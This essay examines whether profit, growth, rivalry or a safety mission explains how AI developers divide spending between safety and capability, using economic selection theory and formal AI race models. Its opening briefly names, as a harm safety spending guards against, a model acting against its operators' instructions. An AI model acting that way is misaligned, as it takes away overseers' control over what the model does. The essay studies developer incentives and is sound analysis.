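# Can a single motive explain how AI developers spend on safety and capability?

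## What single-motive models claim, and the industry they describe

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. They divide their money, computing power and staff time between capability and safety. Capability spending makes models able to do more. Safety spending lowers the chance that a model causes harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by acting against its operators' instructions. The law mostly lets developers decide how to divide their resources between the two. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and noted that most such efforts remain voluntary. Forecasting how much safety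 work gets done therefore requires some view of what motivates developers.

A common shortcut is to use a single-motive model, which derives an AI developer's choices from one objective, such as profit, and the developer's constraints. Such models are appealing because a single objective yields definite predictions, which a list of twelve rarely does.

The behaviour to explain seems odd, because developers warn of catastrophe while competing to build the systems they warn about. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, filed to go public in October 2026 and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School remarked that the company wanted investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Six weeks before the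 filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as believing that even an extra year or two spent on making models follow human intentions could "greatly reduce the risk". Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi found no plan in the filing to slow down alone, and found a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to do its research.

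Observers explain why developers warn about AI while building it by profit (the warnings are marketing or legal cover), by rivalry (no company can risk stopping first) or by mission (it is better that careful people build it). An L.A. Times columnist, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), is inclined to disbelieve the mission and notes that Anthropic cannot assure investors that it will achieve it.

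### Motive, constraint and strategy

People who offer these explanations often talk past each other because they confuse motives, constraints and strategies. A motive is what the decision-makers want for its own sake. A constraint is a limit on what they can do, whatever they want, such as the law, their cash or the terms on which investors will supply more. A strategy is how they choose to serve the motive within the constraints. "OpenAI is racing" describes a strategy, and a developer could race for money, for glory or to keep the technology out of worse hands.

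Companies that seem to share a motive can still choose very different strategies. Meta gave its Llama models away while its competitors charged for access to theirs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) offers a commercial explanation that does not depend on generosity. Meta's main income came from advertising, which free models did not undercut, and as a latecomer it had no other way to become a significant player in the market.

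OpenAI is their example of a motive that runs up against a constraint. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, a non-profit would receive all profits once outside investors had earned an agreed multiple of their stake, reportedly a hundredfold for Microsoft's first billion dollars. Korinek and Vipra infer that OpenAI was not purely a profit-maximiser, though it had to earn enough to pay for computing power. On that account the mission is the motive and revenue the constraint. An organisation in that position will behave commercially much of the time, and an outsider who saw only its behaviour could easily take the constraint for the motive. (In October 2024 OpenAI committed itself to becoming a public benefit corporation, with the non-profit as a minority owner.)

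The law can also constrain developers in the other direction. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because of this duty. If they do, the company would raise less capital. But a duty to balance doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so directors could spend little or a great deal on safety and still claim to have met it.

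### Four candidate motives

A developer that seeks only profit spends on safety until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar in sales or in avoided lawsuits, fines and outages. It ignores harm to people who neither buy from it nor can sue it, which economists call an externality. It applies the same rule to capability spending, and releases a model when another month of testing would cost more in lost sales than it would save in expected losses.

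A developer with a safety mission also counts harm to outsiders. Suppose the last dollar of safety spending returns 60 cents to the company and prevents two dollars of harm to outsiders. A profit-seeking developer would cut back, because it loses 40 cents on that dollar. A developer that values preventing a dollar of outside harm at 20 cents of its own money breaks even (60 cents plus 40), and one that cares more keeps spending. The mission motive therefore implies spending on safety past the point where another dollar pays for itself, and accepting delays that lose money.

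The mission's implications for capability spending are much less clear. Someone who fears the technology might stay well behind the frontier, or might decide that the world is safer with a careful developer in front and build as fast as anyone. Anthropic tells investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes that phrase from the filing as part of a case that Anthropic is best placed to handle the risk. A mission that allows racing as a strategy fits nearly any capability budget. Sceptics are right that this makes the claim hard to refute on capability spending, so safety spending and release dates are a fairer test.

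Another candidate is growth. Managers or investors may value size itself, measured by revenue, users or market share, and accept thin profits or losses to get it. They would push capability spending past the profitable level for as long as someone covered the losses, pay for whatever safety large customers insisted on, and release early and often. In a young industry, this is very hard to distinguish from patient profit-seeking. Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 while its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A company that valued size for its own sake would run up such losses, but so would one that expected to earn them back. The two could be told apart only once expansion stopped promising a return, because a profit-seeker would then cut back.

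The last candidate motive is winning, which means being first to build some system or staying ahead of rivals, with money only as a means. Capability spending then follows rivals' progress more than customers' demand. In the simplest version, developers cut safety spending whenever safety work would slow them down and a rival is close. They also release systems in response to rivals' releases. Korinek and Vipra saw something like this at OpenAI, which repeatedly put out an update shortly after a competitor's model had taken first place on a public leaderboard. But a company that feared losing customers along with first place would do the same.

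| Motive | Safety spending | Capability spending | Release timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Up to the point where it stops paying for itself | Up to the same point | When delay costs more in sales than it saves the company in losses |
| Growth or market share | What customers and investors insist on | Beyond the profitable level, while funding lasts | Early and often |
| Winning | Low when it costs time and a rival is close | As much as the budget allows | Just before or just after rivals |
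| Safety mission | Beyond the level that pays for itself | Undetermined: low, or enough to stay at the frontier | When the risk looks acceptable, even at a loss |

### When two motives look the same

Two motives are observationally equivalent when they predict the same behaviour. Suppose a developer hires a hundred people to make its chatbot safer. A bank that might buy the chatbot worries about leaked customer data and abusive answers, and the new team makes both less likely. A sales director would have hired the team, and so would a founder with a bad conscience. An observer cannot tell which of them made the decision from the team's size or its share of the company's computing power.

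To separate concern for sales from conscience, an observer has to look at cases where the two would lead to different decisions. One is safety work that customers can't see, on failures that would mainly hurt strangers. Another is a change in demand: if buyers stop asking about safety and the company still funds its safety team, protecting sales was probably not the only reason for the team. The most direct evidence is a decision that gives up revenue, time or market position, and pauses and withheld models are the obvious candidates. But a company can give up money this year to build a reputation that brings in more next year, so the size of the sacrifice matters, as does any plausible way of recovering the money.

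Statements are weaker evidence than any of these, because they are easy to make. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over the training and release of its models and not to give in to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. He may mean it, but a chief executive with no interest in safety and nervous corporate customers would have had good reason to make the same promise. The risk warnings in the filing could likewise reflect either candour or legal caution. Jay Ritter, a specialist on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before they list.

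The word "motive" is also ambiguous. Someone who calls a developer a profit-maximiser may be describing what its leaders want, in which case letters, testimony and interviews are relevant. Or they may mean only that the company behaves as though it maximised profit, whatever its managers intend. The usual defence of this as-if reading is that competition removes companies that behave otherwise. Proof that a founder worries about human extinction does not refute the as-if reading if the company still spends what a profit-seeker would. Similarly, a profit model can forecast spending well without proving that anybody at the company is greedy.

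The as-if reading cannot be tested unless its user states a time horizon, because almost any loss could otherwise pass as an investment in later profit. The user also has to say in advance what spending would be too much to count as profit-seeking.

### The developers and their money

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. The five with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its tentative estimates are in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind,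 probably used less than half of that. Together the five probably had less than half of the world total. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, trail them and release models that anyone can download.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Some developers therefore supply their competitors, which is hard to explain with a model that treats one developer's gain as another's loss. Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing power and has committed to invest up to $40 billion in it. At the price of Anthropic's share offering, Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for about $3.1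 billion a month once all of it is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. A developer that cared only about beating Anthropic would presumably not do that unless it needed the money for its own next data centre, and xAI was planning a large expansion at the time.

The industry's stage of maturity determines whom a developer has to satisfy. In the earliest stage, donors pay for research, as they did when OpenAI began in 2015. Next, investors pay for growth in the hope of later returns. OpenAI opened a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing power, and by late 2024 Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion. In the last stage, firms fund themselves from revenue or have public shareholders.

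Not every company goes through all of these stages. Anthropic skipped the donor stage, raising $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that went public long ago and can pay for research with income from other businesses. SpaceX listed in June 2026, raising $75 billion before extra share sales, and Anthropic followed on November 19 with a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

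A company can be publicly listed without being able to support itself on its sales. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion and its commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic can comfortably meet the commitments due within a year, but it will need enormous growth to meet the rest. Its founders and a separate trust hold the deciding votes, so the listing did not give the new shareholders control.

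### How close the rivals are

Market structure covers the number and relative size of rivals, how easily new companies can enter, and how much a company gains by being first. Nearly every single-motive model starts from some market structure, so it matters which one the industry has.

The most quoted measure comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index and records which model ranks highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the top spot between then and June 2026, staying there for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations, that GPT-4 was an outlier at its launch and that competition has become much fiercer since.

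The lead has been far more stable by company than the seven-week figure for individual models suggests, because many of the changes at the top took place within one company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 until OpenAI's own o1 replaced it, giving the company 194 days in the lead. On Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI models also held first place from June 10, 2025 until the count ended in June 2026, apart from 23 days when Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led.

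The lead has also been very thin. Gemini 3 Pro lost first place to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro by about 1.3 points on a scale where the top models score around 160. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, each with a margin of error of several points. Someone modelling a race for first place would see one company mostly in front, while someone modelling how customers choose between products would see nearly identical ones. The index also leaves out models without published scores, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations.

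Free competitors limit what a lead is worth. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag between these models and the best closed ones is roughly how long a leader can charge for an advantage before a free substitute arrives. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, but the lag varies by test. Newer figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to what a paying customer would see, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

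Prices also suggest close rivalry, at least in 2024. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories that had passed the original GPT-4 by November of that year. On the leaderboard they used, people compare two models' answers without a fixed marking scheme, and a gap of Δ points gives the higher model a 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) chance of winning a comparison. The top two models were 37 points apart, so the higher one had a 55.3% chance of winning. Prices hardly covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra likened this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of interchangeable goods undercut each other until price falls to cost. OpenAI still kept a large lead in users and income, which they attributed to its having been first, and a first-mover advantage can outlast any lead in quality.

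Two years later the picture is less clear. Anthropic's profitable quarter suggests that prices are no longer quite at cost, but the loss in the next quarter makes that a weak inference. Entry also looks harder. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise to the top three within 17 months of its founding in 2023 as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter, but the amount needed has since grown enormously. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's share was growing faster than the total. If the two companies started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls that calculation naive, and supply limits could well stop this growth sooner.

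## When competition leaves room for only one motive

If competition eliminates every company that pursues anything but profit, a forecaster can ignore what the leaders of AI developers want. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition does this. The answer depends on how strong competition is and whether anyone else will pay for other aims.

### The selection argument

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argand that maximising profit has no clear meaning when the future is uncertain. Each choice open to a manager has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One project may have a higher average return and another a smaller spread, so it makes no sense to ask which of them maximises profit. Alchian therefore left managers' reasoning out of his theory, in which companies survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses,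 however they reach their decisions.

He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be without knowing anything about the drivers. The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that they kept their workforce the same. Companies that already used less labour now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the industry comes to use less labour relative to capital even though no employer changed their workforce.

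Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the stronger claim that surviving companies behave as if they maximised their expected returns. Companies may act out of habit, calculation or chance, he argued, but those whose behaviour happens to match profit maximisation prosper and can expand, while the rest lose resources and last only if somebody outside supplies more. He rejected interviews as evidence against this, comparing asking businessmen how they make decisions to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

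People often cite Alchian and Friedman together, but Alchian's argument supports much less than Friedman's. In Alchian's account, a company needs some profit, not the most it could make, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. If every developer spent 5% of its revenue on safety work that earned nothing back, none would be at a competitive disadvantage until one stopped. Friedman's exception for companies with outside money is also a large one in this industry, where donors funded OpenAI at first and investors have covered Anthropic's losses.

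Friedman thought the competitive model could fit the same companies for one question and not for another. He expected that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors would give roughly the right answer about how a permanent tax rise affects retail prices, but the wrong answer about the effects of price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors would have cut production when costs rose and prices were fixed, but the cigarette companies increased it. He attributed this to their wish to protect their market shares and brands. Similarly, the profit motive alone might predict what a developer charges for a model but not how long the developer tests it.

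### Survivors that do not maximise profit

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson, who developed the evolutionary idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), doubted that selection was strong enough to support Friedman's conclusion in general. The companies in their theory follow routines, because working out the most profitable course takes more skill and information than they have. In a simple version of the theory, with fixed prices and the same technology open to everyone, selection among routines produces an industry that looks profit-maximising, because the most profitable companies reinvest their earnings and outgrow the others. But this takes time, and it fails if profitable companies choose not to expand or if conditions change before the best routine has spread. AI developers change their products, prices and sources of money within months, which is probably too fast for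 bankruptcy to eliminate many of the less profitable routines.

Luck weakens the argument too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's long survival therefore does not prove that its methods are good unless we know how many companies started. With only about five frontier developers, the survival of two that began with a safety mission is weak evidence either way.

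Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, went further and built a model in which selection eliminates the profit-maximisers. A company's cash at time t is

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

where y is its starting cash, X(t) is its earnings so far, which fluctuate at random, and W(t) is everything the owner has paid out. The company fails when its cash reaches zero. Cash kept in the company protects it against bad luck, but investors would rather have a dollar now than later. A profit-maximising owner therefore lets cash build up to a certain ceiling and pays out the rest. Because the cushion never grows beyond the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it. Failure is certain, although it may take a very long time.

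A company whose owner takes out less than it earns on average has some chance of surviving forever. Suppose a company starts with $100 million, earns an average of $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $20 million, and pays out $8 million a year. Under the standard formula for such a process, its chance of ever failing is exp(−2 × 2 × 100 / 20²), or about 37%.

Investors will back such an owner if the company could earn more than the going rate. Suppose a dollar invested in it could return $1.50, and the market requires only $1.20. The owner can then do as he likes with the other 30 cents. Dutta and Radner found that this freedom disappears if rivals can copy the best company instantly and without limit, because no investor would then accept less than the best company can pay. In AI, copying takes months. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months, which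 leaves owners some freedom. Faster copying would leave them less, because it brings companies' potential returns closer together.

This helps a safety mission less than it first appears to, because the companies that survive in the model are the ones that hoard their surplus. A company that spends its surplus on safety uses up its reserves just as one that pays large dividends does, so it is no more likely to survive. Takeovers, which the model omits, could also stop an owner from hoarding.

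### How other aims persist

A company can sometimes gain by giving up profit. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer considered services whose quality customers cannot check before they pay. The owner of a for-profit company is tempted to cut quality afterwards and keep the savings. An entrepreneur who founds a non-profit can take the savings only as perks, such as shorter hours, and so has less reason to cheat. Customers will pay more for that assurance, and donors will give more. Even a selfish entrepreneur may therefore choose the non-profit form, so the form alone doesn't prove altruism. The assurance is also weaker when the limit on profits is loose. The reported hundredfold cap on Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI would not have restrained anyone until OpenAI was enormously successful.

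Staff can also help fund a mission by accepting smaller bonuses. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled workers who care about what their organisation does and need smaller bonuses to work hard when they share its mission. Competition between employers lets these workers sort themselves into organisations they agree with. A developer with a convincing safety mission might therefore recruit people it could not otherwise afford, and would lose some of them if it dropped the mission.

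Other economists doubted that managers pursue profit even in ordinary companies. William Baumol, in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), proposed that managers of large corporations try to maximize sales, as long as they earn enough profit to keep shareholders content. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that people stop looking once they find an option that is good enough, a behavior he later called satisficing.

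An unexpected fixed cost would help to distinguish these theories. Suppose a developer has to pay a $1 billion settlement. A profit-maximiser that can still borrow doesn't change its capability budget, because the settlement doesn't affect what the next dollar of research will earn. A company of Baumol's kind, already at its minimum profit, has to cut expansion to get back to that minimum. A satisficing company does nothing if its profit is still acceptable. Otherwise it looks for savings, perhaps in the safety team or the travel budget.

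A company that can barely cover its costs can't sacrifice profit for either sales or safety. A company with money to spare can do either, but having the money doesn't determine which it will choose, and a developer may well spend it on trying to beat its rivals.

### When competition erodes a mission

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) treated ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. A manufacturer that cuts its costs by hiring children can lower its prices, which reduces its competitors' incomes and their owners' willingness to pay for adult labour. Some competitors then hire children too, and others close. The practice can spread this way without anyone becoming greedier. Moral pressure works better on a company with rent, which is income above what it needs to stay in business. Shleifer's example is Nike, which protesters can push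 into avoiding child labour because its brand earns it more than its costs. He also thought that competition would improve conduct in the long run by making whole societies richer, but this does little to help a company that faces bankruptcy before then.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, came to a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their model a company chooses both a price p and a level of ethical conduct a. Conduct costs the company c(a) per customer and costs each customer φ(a) in inconvenience, which is negative if customers like it. It brings society a benefit W(a) per customer, to which the company gives weight α. Customers look at the total p + φ(a). Whatever total competition allows, the company does best where

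αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The company improves its conduct until the next improvement would cost it and the customer together as much as the company thinks that improvement is worth. The number of rivals doesn't appear in the equation.

Suppose a safety check costs a chatbot company $1 per subscriber and annoys each subscriber as much as a $2 price rise would, while the company values the harm prevented at $4 per subscriber. The company can add the check and cut its price by $2 without losing any subscribers. It then gives up $3 per subscriber for something it values at $4, whether it has two rivals or twenty. Fiercer competition means the same annoyance drives away more subscribers, but it also reduces the profit lost with each one, and the two effects cancel out.

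These effects stop cancelling out when the price can't fall. If competition has already cut the company's margin to $1 per subscriber, giving up $3 means selling at a loss. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers prefer the less ethical product and competition becomes very intense, every company's conduct converges on what its least ethical rival would choose. One for-profit entrant is enough to cause this in a market of non-profits. Only the good conduct that customers, staff or investors pay for themselves survives. Problems also arise when a regulator or platform fixes the price, because companies can then compete only on other things. Free chatbots may be a similar case, since their price cannot easily go below zero.

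Dewatripont and Tirole therefore disagree with Shleifer mostly about what happens when income falls. In Shleifer's account, owners buy less ethical conduct as they get poorer. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a dollar is worth the same to a company however many it has, so its conduct changes only when it can no longer break even. A developer close to break-even has reason to worry in both accounts.

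Their result also requires the cost of better conduct to grow with sales. The cost of running a filter on every chatbot answer does. The cost of safety research mostly doesn't, because a developer does much of it once for each model, however many people use it. A company that loses half its customers to new rivals has half as many sales to pay for the same research, so competition could reduce this kind of spending even while prices remain flexible.

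Dewatripont and Tirole cite a study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues as evidence. Non-profit hospitals that faced more for-profit competition tied managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results, and donors responded by giving less. This fits the theory, although managers' pay is not a direct measure of patients' care. Thanassoulis (2023), however, found in *Competition and Misconduct* that even markets with many small companies can resist misconduct if companies respond to new entrants by specialising in niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

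### How much mission a company can afford

These arguments fit into one condition. A company can keep up spending s on a mission if

s − b ≤ r + f

Here b is what the mission earns back by attracting customers or recruits, r is rent, and f is the yearly support from people who accept a lower return on their money, including donors who want none. The left side is the mission's net cost, and the right side is what the company can use to cover it.

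The following figures are invented for illustration. Each company spends $100 million a year and would like to spend $20 million of that on safety. The donor-funded laboratory needs $60 million for the research its donors expect, and they let it spend the other $40 million as it likes.

| Company ($ million a year) | b | r | f | Most it can spend (b + r + f) | Can it spend 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
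| Donor-funded laboratory | 5 | 0 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| Company in a crowded market | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | No |
| Company in a concentrated market | 6 | 25 | 0 | 31 | Yes |

The laboratory's safety work has a net cost of $15 million, well within the $40 million available. In the crowded market, the net cost is $14 million but only $6 million is available, so the company has to cut its safety spending to $12 million, whatever its founders believe. In the concentrated market, the net cost is still $14 million, but the company has $25 million of rent to cover it. Its freedom to follow other motives therefore falls in the crowded market and rises again in the concentrated one.

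The dip depends on the numbers. If investors in the crowded market tolerated $12 million a year in lost returns instead of $4 million, the company could just afford its $20 million. A concentrated market can also leave no room if its few companies spend their rent outbidding each other for staff and computers. The condition only limits how much a company can spend. In the concentrated market, an owner who doesn't care about safety will spend the $6 million that pays for itself and keep the rest. Models that assume only a profit motive should therefore predict best in the crowded market, where owners have the least choice. In other markets, a forecaster also needs to know what the people in control want.

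Patient investors make f harder to measure. An investor who waits ten years for a large profit has accepted a later return rather than a lower one. That money can pay for a safety team this year, but the investor expects to get it back. The condition has to hold over the whole period, though a company can violate it for years while its cash lasts.

### Why the room changes as an industry matures

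Steven Klepper's *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996) explains why many industries start with many companies and end up with only a few. At first, companies enter with competing versions of a new product. Those that grow gain more from research into cheaper production, because saving $1 per unit is worth ten times as much to a company that sells ten times as many units. They therefore invest more in this research, their costs fall further, and prices fall too. Eventually newcomers can no longer enter profitably and the smaller companies leave. The United States had more than 200 carmakers around 1909 and only about a dozen by the early 1940s.

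Klepper's account, though not about missions, suggests why r and f move as they do. Before there is a product to sell, r is zero and the work depends on f. Once the market opens, entrants compete rent away and new investors usually want a full return, so f shrinks just as r is at its lowest. After the shakeout, r recovers for the surviving firms, but by then shareholders may have a claim on it. Whether managers can spend it on anything else depends on who holds the votes.

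Frontier AI fits this sequence badly. The cost of computing power has kept the number of frontier developers small from early on, but having few rivals doesn't guarantee much rent, because the leading models are close in quality and free substitutes follow quickly. Developers also have to train a new model every few months to keep up. In Klepper's account, by contrast, competition shifts over time from new products to cheaper production, which lets the leaders keep their advantage for longer. Anthropic's operating profit for the second and third quarters of 2026 combined was only about $400 million. That figure is net of research spending on future models, so it may understate what the company could take out if it stopped growing, though its computing commitments leave it little room to do so.

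Investment in AI also weakens the selection argument. In Alchian's account, firms that lose money disappear, but AI developers with large losses have raised more capital than almost any company in history. For now, their survival depends largely on investors' expectations, and competition for investors creates its own pressures. Shleifer described how young technology companies during the stock-market bubble around 2000 needed high share prices to raise money cheaply, which pushed some of them to manipulate their reported earnings. A developer that needs the next round of funding to survive has a similar reason to favour whatever investors reward, which could be a reputation for care or a faster release.

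Google and Meta are different because their r comes mostly from advertising, where they are already dominant. Competition in AI alone therefore cannot soon force either of them to drop an aim it wants to keep, or to stop spending on AI if the spending turns out to be unprofitable.

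## Models in which winning the race is the motive

Companies with money to spare may spend it on trying to beat their rivals. In several formal models, all of them do, and the modellers work out how much safety each would give up to be first. Most of the models describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. The first developer to build it wins a large prize, while a catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the developers. The modellers chose most of their numbers for illustration, so the models can't be used to estimate how dangerous the race is. They are more useful for working out which facts about the industry would make the race dangerous, and how much the developers' motives matter.

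### A race decided by skill and risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, because cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score.

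Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with no enmity doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model represents motives through e, since everything else in it describes the teams' circumstances.

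Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing anything below s − Δ. The runner-up's AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. It has no reason to overtake as long as

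s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Overtaking would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5). The leader would cut its safety to 0.2 if enmity rose to 1, and would take every precaution if enmity fell to 0.2.

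Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team had the same enmity. If enmity differs between teams, the same algebra shows that the e in the formula is the runner-up's. A leader that doesn't mind losing still cuts its safety to 0.4, because a rival that overtook it would win with even less safety. An outsider who watched the leader cut corners would therefore learn something about the runner-up's motives but very little about the leader's.

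The leader could do better if it could commit in advance to total safety. The runner-up would then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, and a leader with no enmity would much rather lose to a rival at that level than win at 0.4. A developer that cares only about safety should therefore be willing to let a rival overtake it, provided that the rival is nearly as capable and would not cut its safety further.

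### What the teams know

Teams behave differently when they know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain, se/µ, equals the cost, 1/n, so it chooses

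s = µ/(en)

or 1 if that is smaller. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risks.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
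| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it's more likely when they know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on how much capability matters (µ). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is 42% when teams know everyone's capability and 33% when they know only their own.

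More rivals usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

AI developers know a good deal about each other's released models and less about the unreleased ones. The thin lead on Epoch AI's index suggests a small Δ, but nobody knows how many points on that index a developer gains by halving its safety work. In the race model, the team with the higher score always wins, however slightly it leads, but luck would play some part in a real race.

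### More rivals, more danger?

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same industry-wide resources, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

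When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not the firm took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40% chance of working, which would bring its builder $100 billion, and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion. A firm with no rivals would lose $20 billion on average by building it, so it wouldn't. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out loses $60 billion on average. Joining the race and winning half the time cuts that expected loss to $40 billion. The firm would still join even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 73%. An observer might conclude that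 the firm was obsessed with winning, although it joined only to reduce its expected loss.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than a critical number, the extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Above that number, they make a catastrophe more likely. Extra resources therefore do not reliably improve safety, even when the firms themselves fear a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether five frontier developers is above or below the critical number.

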